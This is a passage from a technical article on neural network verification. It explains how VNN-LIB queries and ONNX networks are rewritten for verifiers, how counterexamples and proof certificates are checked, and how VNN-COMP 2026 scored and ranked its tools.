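In the ml4acopf benchmark, a network predicts how to run an electrical grid for given loads. The property limits how far the prediction may violate physical constraints, such as the balance of power at each node. The formula for the flow along a power line contains terms such as $V_i V_j \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$, where $V$ and $\theta$ are the voltages and phase angles at the line's two ends. VNN-LIB has no cosine, so the proposers added a second component to the network that computes the violations. The trained network contains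 only `Gemm` and ReLU operators, which Bright and nnenum can analyse. Neither tool supports the sines and cosines in the added component, and neither entered the benchmark. Nine of the thirteen tools entered ml4acopf in 2026, compared with twelve for LinearizeNN, where the added nodes are linear.

The cersyve benchmark goes further and includes the physical system. Its main network is a safety certificate $B$, which marks a set of states as safe, for instance those with $B(x) \le 0$. One of the properties is that no step leads out of this set. If $\pi$ is the controller and $g$ computes the next state, the file has to evaluate both

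$$B(x) \quad \text{and} \quad B(g(x, \pi(x))).$$

It therefore presumably contains the certificate twice, with the controller and the dynamics feeding the second copy. The verifier receives what looks like one ordinary network. Its inputs are the state variables, and its outputs must satisfy two inequalities.

### Two copies of a network in one file

NN4Sys includes networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return. Their estimates should be monotonic, meaning that a larger input should give a larger output. Checking this involves comparing two runs of the network, and for a VNN-LIB 1.0 query, both runs have to be in the same file.

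The small network shows how to build such a file. The question is whether raising $x_0$ can ever lower $y_0$. Instead of two separate inputs, the merged network takes $x_0$, $x_1$ and a shift $d \ge 0$, and computes

$$D = y_0(x_0 + d,\ x_1) - y_0(x_0,\ x_1).$$

Each copy of $y_0$ needs two ReLUs, so the merged network has four hidden neurons:

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 + x_1 + d), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1 + d),$$
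$$g_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 + x_1), \qquad g_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1),$$

and the output is $D = g_1 + g_2 - g_3 - g_4$. As an ONNX graph, it has a `MatMul`, a `Relu` and another `MatMul`, with the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row of the first matrix adds $d$ to the first two neurons only. For $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = -1$ and $d = 0.5$, the neurons output 0, 1.5, 0 and 1, so $D = 0.5$. Running the original network on (0.5, −1) and (0, −1) gives 1.5 and 1, which also differ by 0.5.

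The query now has three inputs and one output:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)   ; the shift d
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; the difference D

(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= X_2 0.0))
(assert (<= X_2 2.0))

; violation: the output falls by at least 0.001
(assert (<= Y_0 -0.001))
```

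The input region is a box, which nearly every tool accepts, but it is larger than necessary. If the original network only receives values of $x_0$ up to 1, then $x_0 + d$ should also be at most 1, but the box lets it reach 3. An unsat answer still covers all the relevant inputs. After a sat answer, the user has to check that the counterexample has $x_0 + d \le 1$ and translate it back into two inputs for the original network.

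The query is unsat, but the merged file makes this harder to prove. If the verifier bounds each neuron separately, $g_1$ and $g_2$ lie between 0 and 4, and $g_3$ and $g_4$ between 0 and 2, so $D$ could be as low as −4. Even with the best slopes, linear bounds only raise this to −2. The verifier then has to split on $g_3$ and $g_4$, which gives four cases. If $g_3$ is inactive, it is 0, so $g_1$ is at least as large. If $g_3$ is active, $g_1$ is larger by exactly $d$. The same holds for $g_4$ and $g_2$, so $D \ge 0$ in all four cases.

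If a verifier is given the matching pairs of neurons, it doesn't need to split into cases, as the two-copy query in version 2.0 showed. The merged file doesn't label its neurons as copies, so the verifier would have to infer the pairs from the weights. This is one of Roy and colleagues' main objections to merging. Four cases are quick to check, but a network with 20 unstable neurons in the unshifted copy could need up to $2^{20}$ cases, or about a million.

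### Training a different model

Some networks have no equivalent version that current tools can handle, so benchmark proposers train a substitute. For example, NN4Sys includes a large network that replaces a tree of networks and predicts where a database stores a record. The property to verify is that the large network's prediction error stays within a limit. Proving this doesn't bound the original tree's error, because the two models' errors can differ.

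The vision transformers in the competition are also substitutes. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow, with batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Unlike folding, this replacement changes the function the network computes. The models classify about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The YOLO benchmark keeps the output format of YOLOv2, an object detector, but replaces its *backbone*, the part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. The input is an image of 52 by 52 pixels. The output has five candidate boxes for each of 169 grid cells, or 21,125 numbers. The property requires at least one box to identify the object with enough confidence. The smaller detector keeps some of what makes detection hard to verify, such as the large structured output, but proving the property for it doesn't prove it for the full detector.

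LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's dynamics with a ReLU approximation. This avoids the trigonometric functions that ml4acopf keeps, so more tools can read the file, but the equations are no longer exact.

These substitutes are reasonable for a competition, which needs problems that tools can attempt. Someone who needs a guarantee for a product can also use a substitute, provided they deploy that substitute. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a tool built for this purpose. The user chooses layers to drop or shrink, or residual connections to remove. R4V then trains the smaller network to reproduce the original's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. The two networks are not guaranteed to be equivalent.

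They tried it on DAVE-2, a network that computes steering angles from camera images. The error below is the mean squared difference between the new network's outputs and the original's.

| Version of DAVE-2 | Neurons | Average time per property | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 20,000 s, ending in "unknown" | 0 |
| Some layers dropped | 74,045 | 5,000 s | 0.008 |
| Six layers dropped | 161 | 30 s | 0.062 |

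The middle version is suitable if the developers accept an error of 0.01 and a wait of three hours. It has only 10% fewer neurons than the original but takes a quarter of the time. Because an average error can include a few large ones, the new network needs the same testing as any other before it steers a car.

### What version 2.0 makes unnecessary

VNN-LIB 2.0 removes the need for several of these changes, but not for those that depend on what a tool can analyse.

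| Change | Example | Under version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging copies of a network | NN4Sys | Unnecessary: declare the network twice and mark it `equal-to` |
| Copying inputs to the outputs | LinearizeNN | Unnecessary: an assertion can combine inputs and outputs |
| Joining two networks in sequence | cGAN | Unnecessary, but needs an equality for every connecting value |
| Adding the dynamics | cersyve | Unnecessary if the dynamics are polynomial |
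| Adding sines and cosines | ml4acopf | Still necessary |
| Folding, replacing or stacking layers | DNNV, TLLVerifyBench | Depends on the tool |

LinearizeNN's skip connection may not have been strictly necessary. If version 1.0 had the same arithmetic, as Roy and colleagues say, it could presumably express the condition too. But many tools expected a box of inputs and separate constraints on the outputs, and a benchmark they couldn't parse would have been of little use.

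The component added to the network for ml4acopf could be smaller, because VNN-LIB 2.0 allows products of variables. The network would only have to compute the sines and cosines, and the query could combine them with the voltages. The tree of networks in NN4Sys might not need a substitute. A user could declare the first network and one second-stage network, require their inputs to be equal, and restrict the first network's output to the range that selects that second-stage network. This takes one query for each second-stage network.

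The 2026 benchmarks don't take advantage of this yet. LinearizeNN, cersyve, ml4acopf and NN4Sys still had version 1.0 queries, which need the altered networks.

Until tools support the new constructs well, users will keep verifying files that nobody deploys. If a team retrains its network and forgets to rebuild the merged file, the verifier will still prove properties of the old weights. A script that generates the merged file from the deployed one each time avoids this.

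### Checking that the files agree

A user who has rewritten a network should compare the new file with the deployed one, as after an export. For a merged file, the user runs the deployed network twice and subtracts the results. For max pooling, the test should include inputs that make the pooled values as low as possible, because an invalid lower bound shows up only on those inputs. Small differences are normal even after a correct rewrite. Folding batch normalisation, for example, rounds the weights once more and changes the order of operations.

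Linear steps allow a stronger test. For a linear layer with $n$ inputs, the outputs at the zero vector and at the $n$ vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere fully determine the weights and bias. If the original and folded versions agree at these $n + 1$ points, they agree everywhere, apart from rounding. This also works for several linear layers in a row, but not across a ReLU.

A verifier can check the whole rewritten network against the original with the kind of VNN-LIB 2.0 query that compares a network with its retrained successor. An unsat answer proves that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than the chosen limit in the region. In version 1.0, the same check needs another merged file. The verifier must be able to read the original network, so if the network was rewritten to remove an unsupported operator, the check needs a different verifier that supports it. Both files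 must also use the same opset.

Such queries can be difficult, as the timeouts in CAISAR's comparison of two networks showed. A rewritten network should be easier to compare with the original than an independently trained one, because most of its neurons still have an exact counterpart. A verifier could use the `isomorphic-to` marker as a cue to look for these counterparts, but the marker requires both files to have the same graph, and rewriting usually changes the graph.

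## Checking a verifier's answer

A sat answer comes with a counterexample, which anyone can run through the network. Since an unsat answer has no counterexample, a user can gain confidence in it by testing the verifier on problems with known answers or by asking for a proof that a second program can check.

### Running the counterexample

To check a counterexample, the user takes the input from the verifier's output file, converts it to the network's element type and tests every input assertion on the converted numbers. The user then runs the network on the converted input in a reference runtime, usually ONNX Runtime, and tests the output assertions on the result. For the small network with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the counterexample (0.8, 0.7) passes both tests.

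Converting an input to 32-bit floats can move it out of the region. With $\epsilon = 0.18$, the worst corner is (0.82, 0.68), but the nearest 32-bit floats are about 0.819999993 and 0.680000007. Both are just outside their bounds, so a strict check rejects the counterexample even though the property is false. A verifier can usually avoid this by moving the input slightly inwards. At (0.83, 0.67), for example, class 1 still leads by 0.18.

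The check should ignore any outputs that the verifier reports. Kaulen and colleagues found that some entrants in the 2025 competition omitted the outputs from their counterexample files, and others reported outputs that differed from ONNX Runtime's. The organisers discarded all the reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. This is safer for users too, because a verifier that misinterprets an operator will report outputs that contain the same error.

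### Real numbers and floating point

A verifier and a runtime can give different results even if neither has a bug. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, which the `real` type in VNN-LIB 2.0 explicitly permits, while the deployed network rounds after almost every operation.

The small network shows the effect when $x_0$ is fixed at 0.75 and $x_1$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.49999998. In exact arithmetic, $y_0$ is 1.5 and $y_1 = 2x_1 + 0.5$ is at most 1.49999996, so class 0 always wins and the query is unsat. One of the 32-bit floats in this range is $0.5 - 2^{-25}$, or about 0.49999997. For this input, the exact value of $h_1$ is $1.25 - 2^{-25}$, which the runtime rounds to 1.25. Further rounding makes both outputs exactly 1.5. A tie counts as a violation, so the query is sat for the network that runs.

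Verifiers also calculate in floating point. α,β-CROWN, for example, uses 32-bit or 64-bit floats. Unless a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, its bounds may exclude a value that the network can produce.

Even a difference of $10^{-7}$ can matter, because rounding errors accumulate in large networks. According to Manino and colleagues, the resulting discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs to a trained network that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed a network whose weights caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. An attacker can therefore use rounding errors to look for violations that a proof over real numbers rules out.

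A user can leave room for rounding by asking for more than the property needs. In version 2.0, the output condition of the robustness query could become

```
(assert (>= (+ Y[0,1] 0.001) Y[0,0]))
```

This counts an input as a violation unless class 0 leads by more than 0.001. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the smallest lead is 0.1, so the query is still unsat. The proof now holds even if rounding changes the difference between the scores by up to 0.001. The rounding errors in this network are several thousand times smaller than that. In a large network, the user can only estimate them, for instance by comparing 32-bit and 64-bit runs.

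The alternative is to verify the code that runs. Manino and colleagues translated two groups of problems from the 2022 competition into C for their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0. A converter called onnx2c turns each network into C code. A short main function assigns the inputs arbitrary values within their bounds, runs the network, and signals an error if the outputs break the property. The two groups contain 333 properties of six small networks, and competition tools had reported counterexamples for 208 of them.

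When Manino and colleagues replayed these counterexamples in C, they confirmed a violation for 206 of the 208 properties. None of the recorded counterexamples for the other two properties worked (five for one and six for the other), so they removed both from the benchmark. The 1% failure rate is reassuring, but it covers only properties with counterexamples. For the 125 properties with an unsat answer, Manino and colleagues had to trust verifiers that reason over real numbers. Of the eight software verifiers they tested, only CBMC solved any of the competition's problems, and it solved 80.

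### The competition's rule for counterexamples

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints within a fixed tolerance, because a strict rule would have penalised tools for tiny numerical differences. Ladner and colleagues explain that this rule is flawed because relaxing the constraints changes the problem.

For the small network with $\epsilon = 0.12499$, the smallest margin is $0.5 - 4\epsilon = 0.00004$, so the query is unsat. If the organisers accept inputs that miss their bounds by up to 0.0001, the worst corner moves from (0.87501, 0.62499) to (0.87491, 0.62509), where class 1 leads by 0.00036. A tool could return this point and have its sat answer accepted, even though another tool had correctly proved the property for the original region.

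In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to meet its constraints exactly. They recomputed the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime (1.26.0) on a CPU and allowed a tolerance of 0.0001 only on the output constraints.

| Input | Recomputed outputs | Sat answer | Other tools' unsat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within its bounds | Meet the constraints exactly | Full points | Count as wrong |
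| Within its bounds | Miss by at most 0.0001 | Full points | Not affected |
| Within its bounds | Miss by more | Counts as wrong | Not affected |
| Outside its bounds | Any | Counts as wrong | Not affected |

With $\epsilon = 0.12499$, a tool can no longer use the point outside the region, but it can return the original corner, (0.87501, 0.62499), where the outputs are 1.75002 and 1.74998. The condition $y_1 \ge y_0$ fails there by 0.00004, which is within the tolerance, so the answer gets full points. An unsat answer also gets full points. The same happens for any $\epsilon$ from 0.124975 up to, but not including, 0.125. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both get full points, but the one that relies on the tolerance can't be used to refute a correct proof.

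Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise, because the reference run is also a floating-point computation. The tie at (0.75, 0.49999997) would pass as an exact counterexample, so a tool that had correctly proved the property over real numbers would lose points. The organisers also ran the check on the type of machine each team had chosen, so two tools could get different verdicts on the same borderline input.

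An absolute tolerance also doesn't adjust to the size of a network's scores. A tolerance of 0.0001 is loose when scores differ by only a few thousandths, but when they are around 10,000, neighbouring 32-bit floats are about 0.001 apart, so a single rounding step can exceed it.

Someone checking a network for a product can run the counterexample on the deployed software and hardware, so they don't need a compromise between tools. If the property fails on the deployed system, the result in exact arithmetic doesn't matter.

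### Agate's rejected counterexamples

A verifier can find a violation and then fail to report it correctly, as Agate did in 2026. Its developer, David Shriver, explains in Ladner and colleagues' report that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output made them invalid. The results list 955 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for Agate, and no accepted sat answer on any benchmark. NeuralSAT had the next most rejected answers, with 94.

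A comparison with α,β-CROWN's results indicates how much of this the bug explains.

| Benchmark | Violations confirmed by α,β-CROWN | Agate's rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 662 | 661 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 46 |
| Collins RUL (remaining life of aircraft parts) | 17 | 17 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 12 | 12 |
| cGAN | 12 | 18 |
| ml4acopf | 6 | 15 |

The numbers in the first four rows almost match, as they would if Agate's search had found real violations and only the reporting was broken. The last two rows don't fit this explanation. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties in ml4acopf, so at least 8 of Agate's 15 rejected answers concerned properties that α,β-CROWN had proved. Either those proofs are wrong or Agate had another fault. Shriver says only that the bug contributed to the poor result.

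He has since fixed the bug and improved Agate's tests. The check described above would have caught it before the competition if the check had read the finished output file. A check on the input in the program's memory could have passed, because the damage happened afterwards.

### What agreement between tools can show

The competition can detect a false unsat answer only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox bases its unsat answers on samples rather than proofs, yet in 2026 it received points for 204 of them and lost points for only two answers of any kind. On cGAN, nine of its unsat answers counted as correct, while no other tool proved more than eight properties. Most of SobolBox's answers are probably right, but a tool can avoid most penalties without being sound.

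Developers can test soundness more directly by checking the bounds the verifier computes. ACT, for example, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that each result lies within its computed bounds. For the small network with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the second hidden sum, $x_0 - x_1$, lies between −0.1 and 1.1. If a bug made the verifier compute a lower bound of 0, the input (0.72, 0.78) would reveal it, because the sum there is −0.06. This test can expose a wrong bound even if the final answer is right. But it can miss an error that affects only a small part of the region, and it won't find a mistake in the code that combines the cases after a split.

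### Problems with known answers

A more systematic test is to give the verifier problems whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark does this by turning logical formulas into networks. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", which is true if exactly one of a and b is true. The inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ represent a and b, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause fails:

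$$c_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_0 - x_1), \qquad c_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 + x_1 - 1).$$

The first output is $y_1 = 1 - c_1 - c_2$, which is 1 if both clauses hold. But the input (0.5, 0.5) also gives $y_1 = 1$, although it doesn't represent any assignment of true and false. A second output excludes such inputs:

$$y_2 = \big(x_0 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_0 - 1)\big) + \big(x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1)\big).$$

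Each bracket is the distance from the input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so $y_2$ is 0 only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. A solution to the query is a pair of inputs between 0 and 1 with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. The query is sat exactly when the formula can be true. One solution is (1, 0).

Manino and colleagues construct each formula so that its answer is known without solving it. For a satisfiable formula, they choose the truth values first and then generate random clauses that agree with them. For an unsatisfiable one, they start with the contradiction "a and not a", then repeatedly replace a clause $C$ with two clauses, "$C$ or b" and "$C$ or not b". Together the two new clauses are equivalent to $C$, so the formula remains contradictory as it grows.

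Rounding is unlikely to explain a wrong answer on these networks. If $y_2$ is at most 0.0001, every input is within 0.0001 of 0 or 1. If the nearest truth values make any clause false, $y_1$ is then almost 0, far below the required 1. The competition's output tolerance therefore can't make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable.

The 2026 benchmark had 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. CORA answered all 50 unsatisfiable formulas and 49 of the satisfiable ones correctly, but lost points on the remaining one. SuperSimple lost points on 14 formulas, even though its method is sound in theory. The published totals don't show whether points were lost for false proofs or invalid counterexamples. Every network in the benchmark has a single hidden layer, so it tests only a small part of a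 verifier's code and wouldn't expose, for example, a bug in how a tool handles convolution.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, which tests verifiers on larger networks. Its two networks, one of them residual, have about 12,000 inputs and use convolutions, ReLUs and reshaping operations. The team designed some of the 60 properties to have counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. Because the team knows these counterexamples, it can identify a false claim of proof even if no tool finds one. On an ordinary benchmark, that claim would stand.

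In 2026, the counterexamples were hard to find with simple methods. SuperSimple's gradient-based attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39 and NeuralSAT 13. Five tools each proved 14 properties. NeuralSAT lost points on eight instances, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had designed the benchmark, lost points on one. Again, the totals don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

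The organisers didn't use either benchmark's known answers for scoring in 2026, though Ladner and colleagues plan to explore doing so. Unless the scoring uses those answers, a tool that claims to have proved a property that has a hidden counterexample loses points only if a competitor finds a counterexample.

Such tests have proved useful in software verification. Manino and colleagues work on ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, and ran its past versions on NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The benchmark's answers are reliable because many follow from how the problems were constructed, and for functions with a single input the team could try every 32-bit float. ESBMC's versions from around 2022 and 2023 gave up to 295 wrong verdicts. The cause was a faulty implementation of an unrelated proof method, which the developers discovered only after releasing the first version of the benchmark. The 2024 version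 gave no wrong verdicts, but the 2025 version gave ten, which shows that a verifier can pass the tests in one release and fail them in the next. The 2026 version again gave none.

### Proofs that another program can check

Tests can find bugs in a verifier, but they can't establish that a particular unsat answer is right. A *proof certificate* records the verifier's reasoning so that a much simpler program can confirm the answer without repeating the search.

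For the small network with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the certificate can be very short. The checker first confirms that $x_0 - x_1$ is at least $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, so the second ReLU is active and $y_1 - y_0 = 0.5 - 2(x_0 - x_1)$. In any violation, the three quantities $x_0 - 0.9$, $0.6 - x_1$ and $y_1 - y_0$ would all have to be at least 0. But

$$2(x_0 - 0.9) + 2(0.6 - x_1) + (y_1 - y_0) = -0.1$$

for every input in the region. Quantities that are all at least 0 can't add up to a negative number, so no violation exists. The certificate only needs the multipliers 2, 2 and 1. Finding the right multipliers may take a solver a long time in a large problem, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions.

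If the verifier splits the problem, the certificate needs a set of multipliers for each case. One earlier example was the claim that class 0 never scores above 2.62 when $\epsilon = 0.3$, which required a split on the second neuron. In a violation, $y_0 - 2.62$ would be positive. The certificate for the active case, where $y_0 = 2x_0$, is

$$2(1.3 - x_0) + (y_0 - 2.62) = -0.02,$$

and for the inactive case, where $y_0 = x_0 + x_1$, it is

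$$(1.3 - x_0) + (0.8 - x_1) + (y_0 - 2.62) = -0.52.$$

A proof with a million cases needs a million such lists, so a certificate can be much larger than the network. Operators that are not piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid, make checking harder because the checker must also confirm that each relaxation encloses the curve.

The checker also has to know exactly what the query and the network mean. Roy and colleagues cite VNN-LIB 1.0's lack of defined semantics as one obstacle to certificates. ONNX's informal definitions remain another obstacle.

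Research on certificates goes back at least to 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers are among those working on them. But the organisers of the 2026 competition didn't ask for any, and Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal. SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers, already penalises answers without a valid proof, but it relies on other specialised verifiers to check the proofs. Manino and colleagues point out that these verifiers can be wrong too. They preferred to compare the tools' answers with known ones.

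Even a correct certificate does not solve the rounding problem if it treats the network as a function on real numbers. For the query that fixes $x_0$ at 0.75, such a certificate would prove that class 0 always wins in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network would still produce the tie.

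## Comparing verifiers on shared benchmarks

The most extensive public evidence for choosing between verifiers that accept the same files comes from VNN-COMP, whose organisers run every entrant on the same networks and queries. The ranking adds up scores from many benchmarks, so a tool's place depends on both how many benchmarks it can read and how much it can prove.

### From proposal to score

Entrants and outsiders can propose benchmarks for VNN-COMP. According to the competition's website, proposals should include ONNX networks, VNN-LIB queries and a way to generate instances from a random seed. The teams that enter tools then vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark needs votes from half of the teams to enter the regular track and a single vote to enter the extended track, which has its own ranking.

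The proposer sets a time limit for each instance. The limits in one benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows 100 instances 3.6 minutes each. The organisers didn't enforce this strictly in 2026, since LinearizeNN's limits add up to 15 hours. Each team chooses one of three rented Amazon machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, another has 32 and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the third has eight and an older GPU. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on the machine with the 24 GB GPU, and the other three (nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple) ran on the one without a GPU. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start, from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT, and adjust the time limits accordingly.

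A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. A tool that meets the time limit earns no extra points for speed. On the first ACAS Xu instance, α,β-CROWN took 2.4 seconds and NNV took 98, and both got 10 points.

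The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the tool with the most points gets 100. On SoundnessBench, Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and no wrong ones, for 530 points. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, for $590 - 150 = 440$ points. Vibecheck's score is therefore 100 and α,β-CROWN's is

$$100 \times \frac{440}{530} = 83.0.$$

If α,β-CROWN had left the last instance unanswered, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8.

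A tool with a negative total on a benchmark scores 0 there. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 that the organisers rejected, for $9{,}630 - 12{,}900 = -3{,}270$ points. It also fell below zero on SoundnessBench. If it had withheld its rejected answers on these two benchmarks, its overall total would have risen by about 140 points and it would have finished third instead of fourth. Small rule changes can also alter the ranking. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, a tolerance of one millionth in the check on counterexamples was enough to make NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place.

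Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. The best tools solved all 12 instances of cersyve and all 1,080 of safeNLP, so one cersyve instance is worth as much as 90 safeNLP instances. Without scaling, safeNLP alone would provide about a third of all the points. But scaling also means that a single mistake on a small benchmark can greatly reduce a tool's score. One wrong answer on cersyve cancels 15 correct ones, and the benchmark has only 12 instances.

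The scores also depend on which other tools enter. On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 for 123 proofs because ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. Without ACT's results, which would be hard to refute, the same 123 proofs would have scored 100. A tool can therefore score 100 without solving every instance, as α,β-CROWN did on the traffic signs, where it proved no properties.

### What the 2026 ranking measures

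The table gives the regular-track scores that Ladner and colleagues report, out of a possible 2,400. The last two columns are calculated from their results for individual benchmarks.

| Place | Tool | Score | Benchmarks with a result | Average per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 24 | 97.7 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 24 | 94.9 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 24 | 75.6 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 22 | 78.4 |
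| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 19 | 60.5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 13 | 81.2 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 11 | 91.0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 20 | 49.2 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 16 | 41.6 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 11 | 59.1 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 12 | 40.8 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 11 | 41.0 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The counts in the table come from the separate results for each benchmark, and the scores there add up to the published totals apart from rounding. Ladner and colleagues also publish a list of how many regular benchmarks each tool took part in, but it gives 25 for Vibecheck when the track has only 24. Its counts for five other tools are also one too high, perhaps because it includes the trivial networks that the organisers use to measure start-up time.

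Bright, which its developers entered in only 11 benchmarks, finished seventh but has the third-highest average. On those 11, Bright scored 1000.5, PyRAT 995.4, NeuralSAT 948.0 and NNV 810.7. NNV finished two places above Bright because it earned another 338.8 points on eight benchmarks that Bright didn't enter, an average of 42 each. Some of these eight use operators that Bright doesn't support, such as the sigmoids in the distribution-shift benchmark. Bright could presumably have analysed others, such as Collins RUL, whose networks contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs. A missing result can therefore reflect the developers' priorities or lack of time rather than the limits of the tool.

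An average can also be misleadingly high, because the organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. CORA's developers say they entered 17 regular benchmarks, but CORA has results for only 13. Its average over those 13 is 81, which falls to 62 if the four missing benchmarks count as zero. NNV's developers entered the whole track, and counting every benchmark in it lowers NNV's average from 60 to 48. Bright has a result on every benchmark its developers entered, so its average stays at 91, but they also chose which benchmarks to enter.

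The total score rewards breadth, which suits many users. A team that expects to verify several networks over the next few years can't know which operators they will contain, and a verifier that rejects the file is useless however good its bounds are. The total also gives developers a reason to support more of ONNX, which is tedious work that rarely leads to a publication. The shared formats were meant in large part to fix incompatibility between tools, so it makes sense for the competition to reward compatibility.

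The total score doesn't separate compatibility from other abilities. A tool that can't parse a file gets the same 0 as one that reads the file, searches for two minutes and runs out of time. A tool can also find counterexamples without computing any bounds. n2v proved nothing on eight of its 20 benchmarks but earned 244 points on them, a quarter of its total. Its eighth place could easily mislead someone who wants proofs.

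Coverage matters even more in the extended track, where the table lists only six tools. One of its benchmarks, Smart Turn, has results from just two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. Neither Bright nor NeuralSAT has an extended-track score, so that ranking doesn't show how they would do on such problems.

### Comparing tools on problems they all entered

How much each verifier can prove is easier to judge on a common set of problems. The eight highest-ranked tools all entered ten of the regular benchmarks: ACAS Xu, CIFAR-100, CORA, LinearizeNN, MalBeWare, MetaRoom, safeNLP, SAT ReLU, TinyImageNet and TLLVerifyBench. The averages and totals below are again calculated from the published results, with missing results counted as 0.

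| Tool | Place in the regular track | Average score on the ten | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 99.9 | 1,191 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 99.8 | 1,189 |
| Bright | 7 | 93.2 | 968 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 91.7 | 1,042 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 85.8 | 1,098 |
| NNV | 5 | 76.3 | 835 |
| CORA | 6 | 73.0 | 750 |
| n2v | 8 | 58.8 | 444 |

The two leaders are still ahead and almost level. Bright is third by average score, but NeuralSAT proved more properties than either Bright or PyRAT. A score of 0 on safeNLP lowers NeuralSAT's average, although 390 of its 1,098 proofs come from that benchmark. NNV's entry includes its probabilistic mode, whose unsat answers earn the same credit as proofs, so NNV's count of 835 may include some of these answers.

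The choice of common benchmarks also affects the ranking. CORA has no result on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Without these two benchmarks, its average rises to 91.2 and it moves from seventh to fifth. Leaving them out would be right if an unsupported operator caused the failures, but wrong if the aim is to measure proving power, because CORA's developers entered both and the tool failed on every instance. The ranking doesn't show which choice is right, but the organisers publish each tool's result files and the scoring scripts, so readers interested in a particular network can look up individual instances and recompute the scores.

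If verifiers are compared only on benchmarks where they all have results, each tool that supports few kinds of network makes the shared set smaller. Only ACAS Xu, safeNLP and SAT ReLU have results from all thirteen entrants. All three use small fully connected ReLU networks, so a comparison on them would not show how the tools perform on the convolutional networks and transformers that many users care about. It is more useful to compare two or three candidate tools on benchmarks whose networks resemble the user's own, and to count proofs, counterexamples, timeouts and errors separately.

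The organisers have also made it easier to run new comparisons. In 2026 they released their evaluation platform as open-source software, mainly to reduce the cost of test runs on Amazon. It runs a tool in a Docker container on a laboratory's own server, following the same procedure as the competition. A company could presumably use it to test several verifiers on its own networks and queries.

### Who chooses the problems

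Entrants propose many of the benchmarks they are ranked on. At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from people with a tool in the competition, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, one of them with outside collaborators. Organisers also worked on tools in the competition: Stanley Bak on Vibecheck and nnenum, Taylor Johnson and Ben Wooding on NNV and n2v, Tobias Ladner on CORA, ThanhVu Nguyen on NeuralSAT, and Konstantin Kaulen on SuperSimple. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where most people who know how to write a good benchmark also build verifiers.

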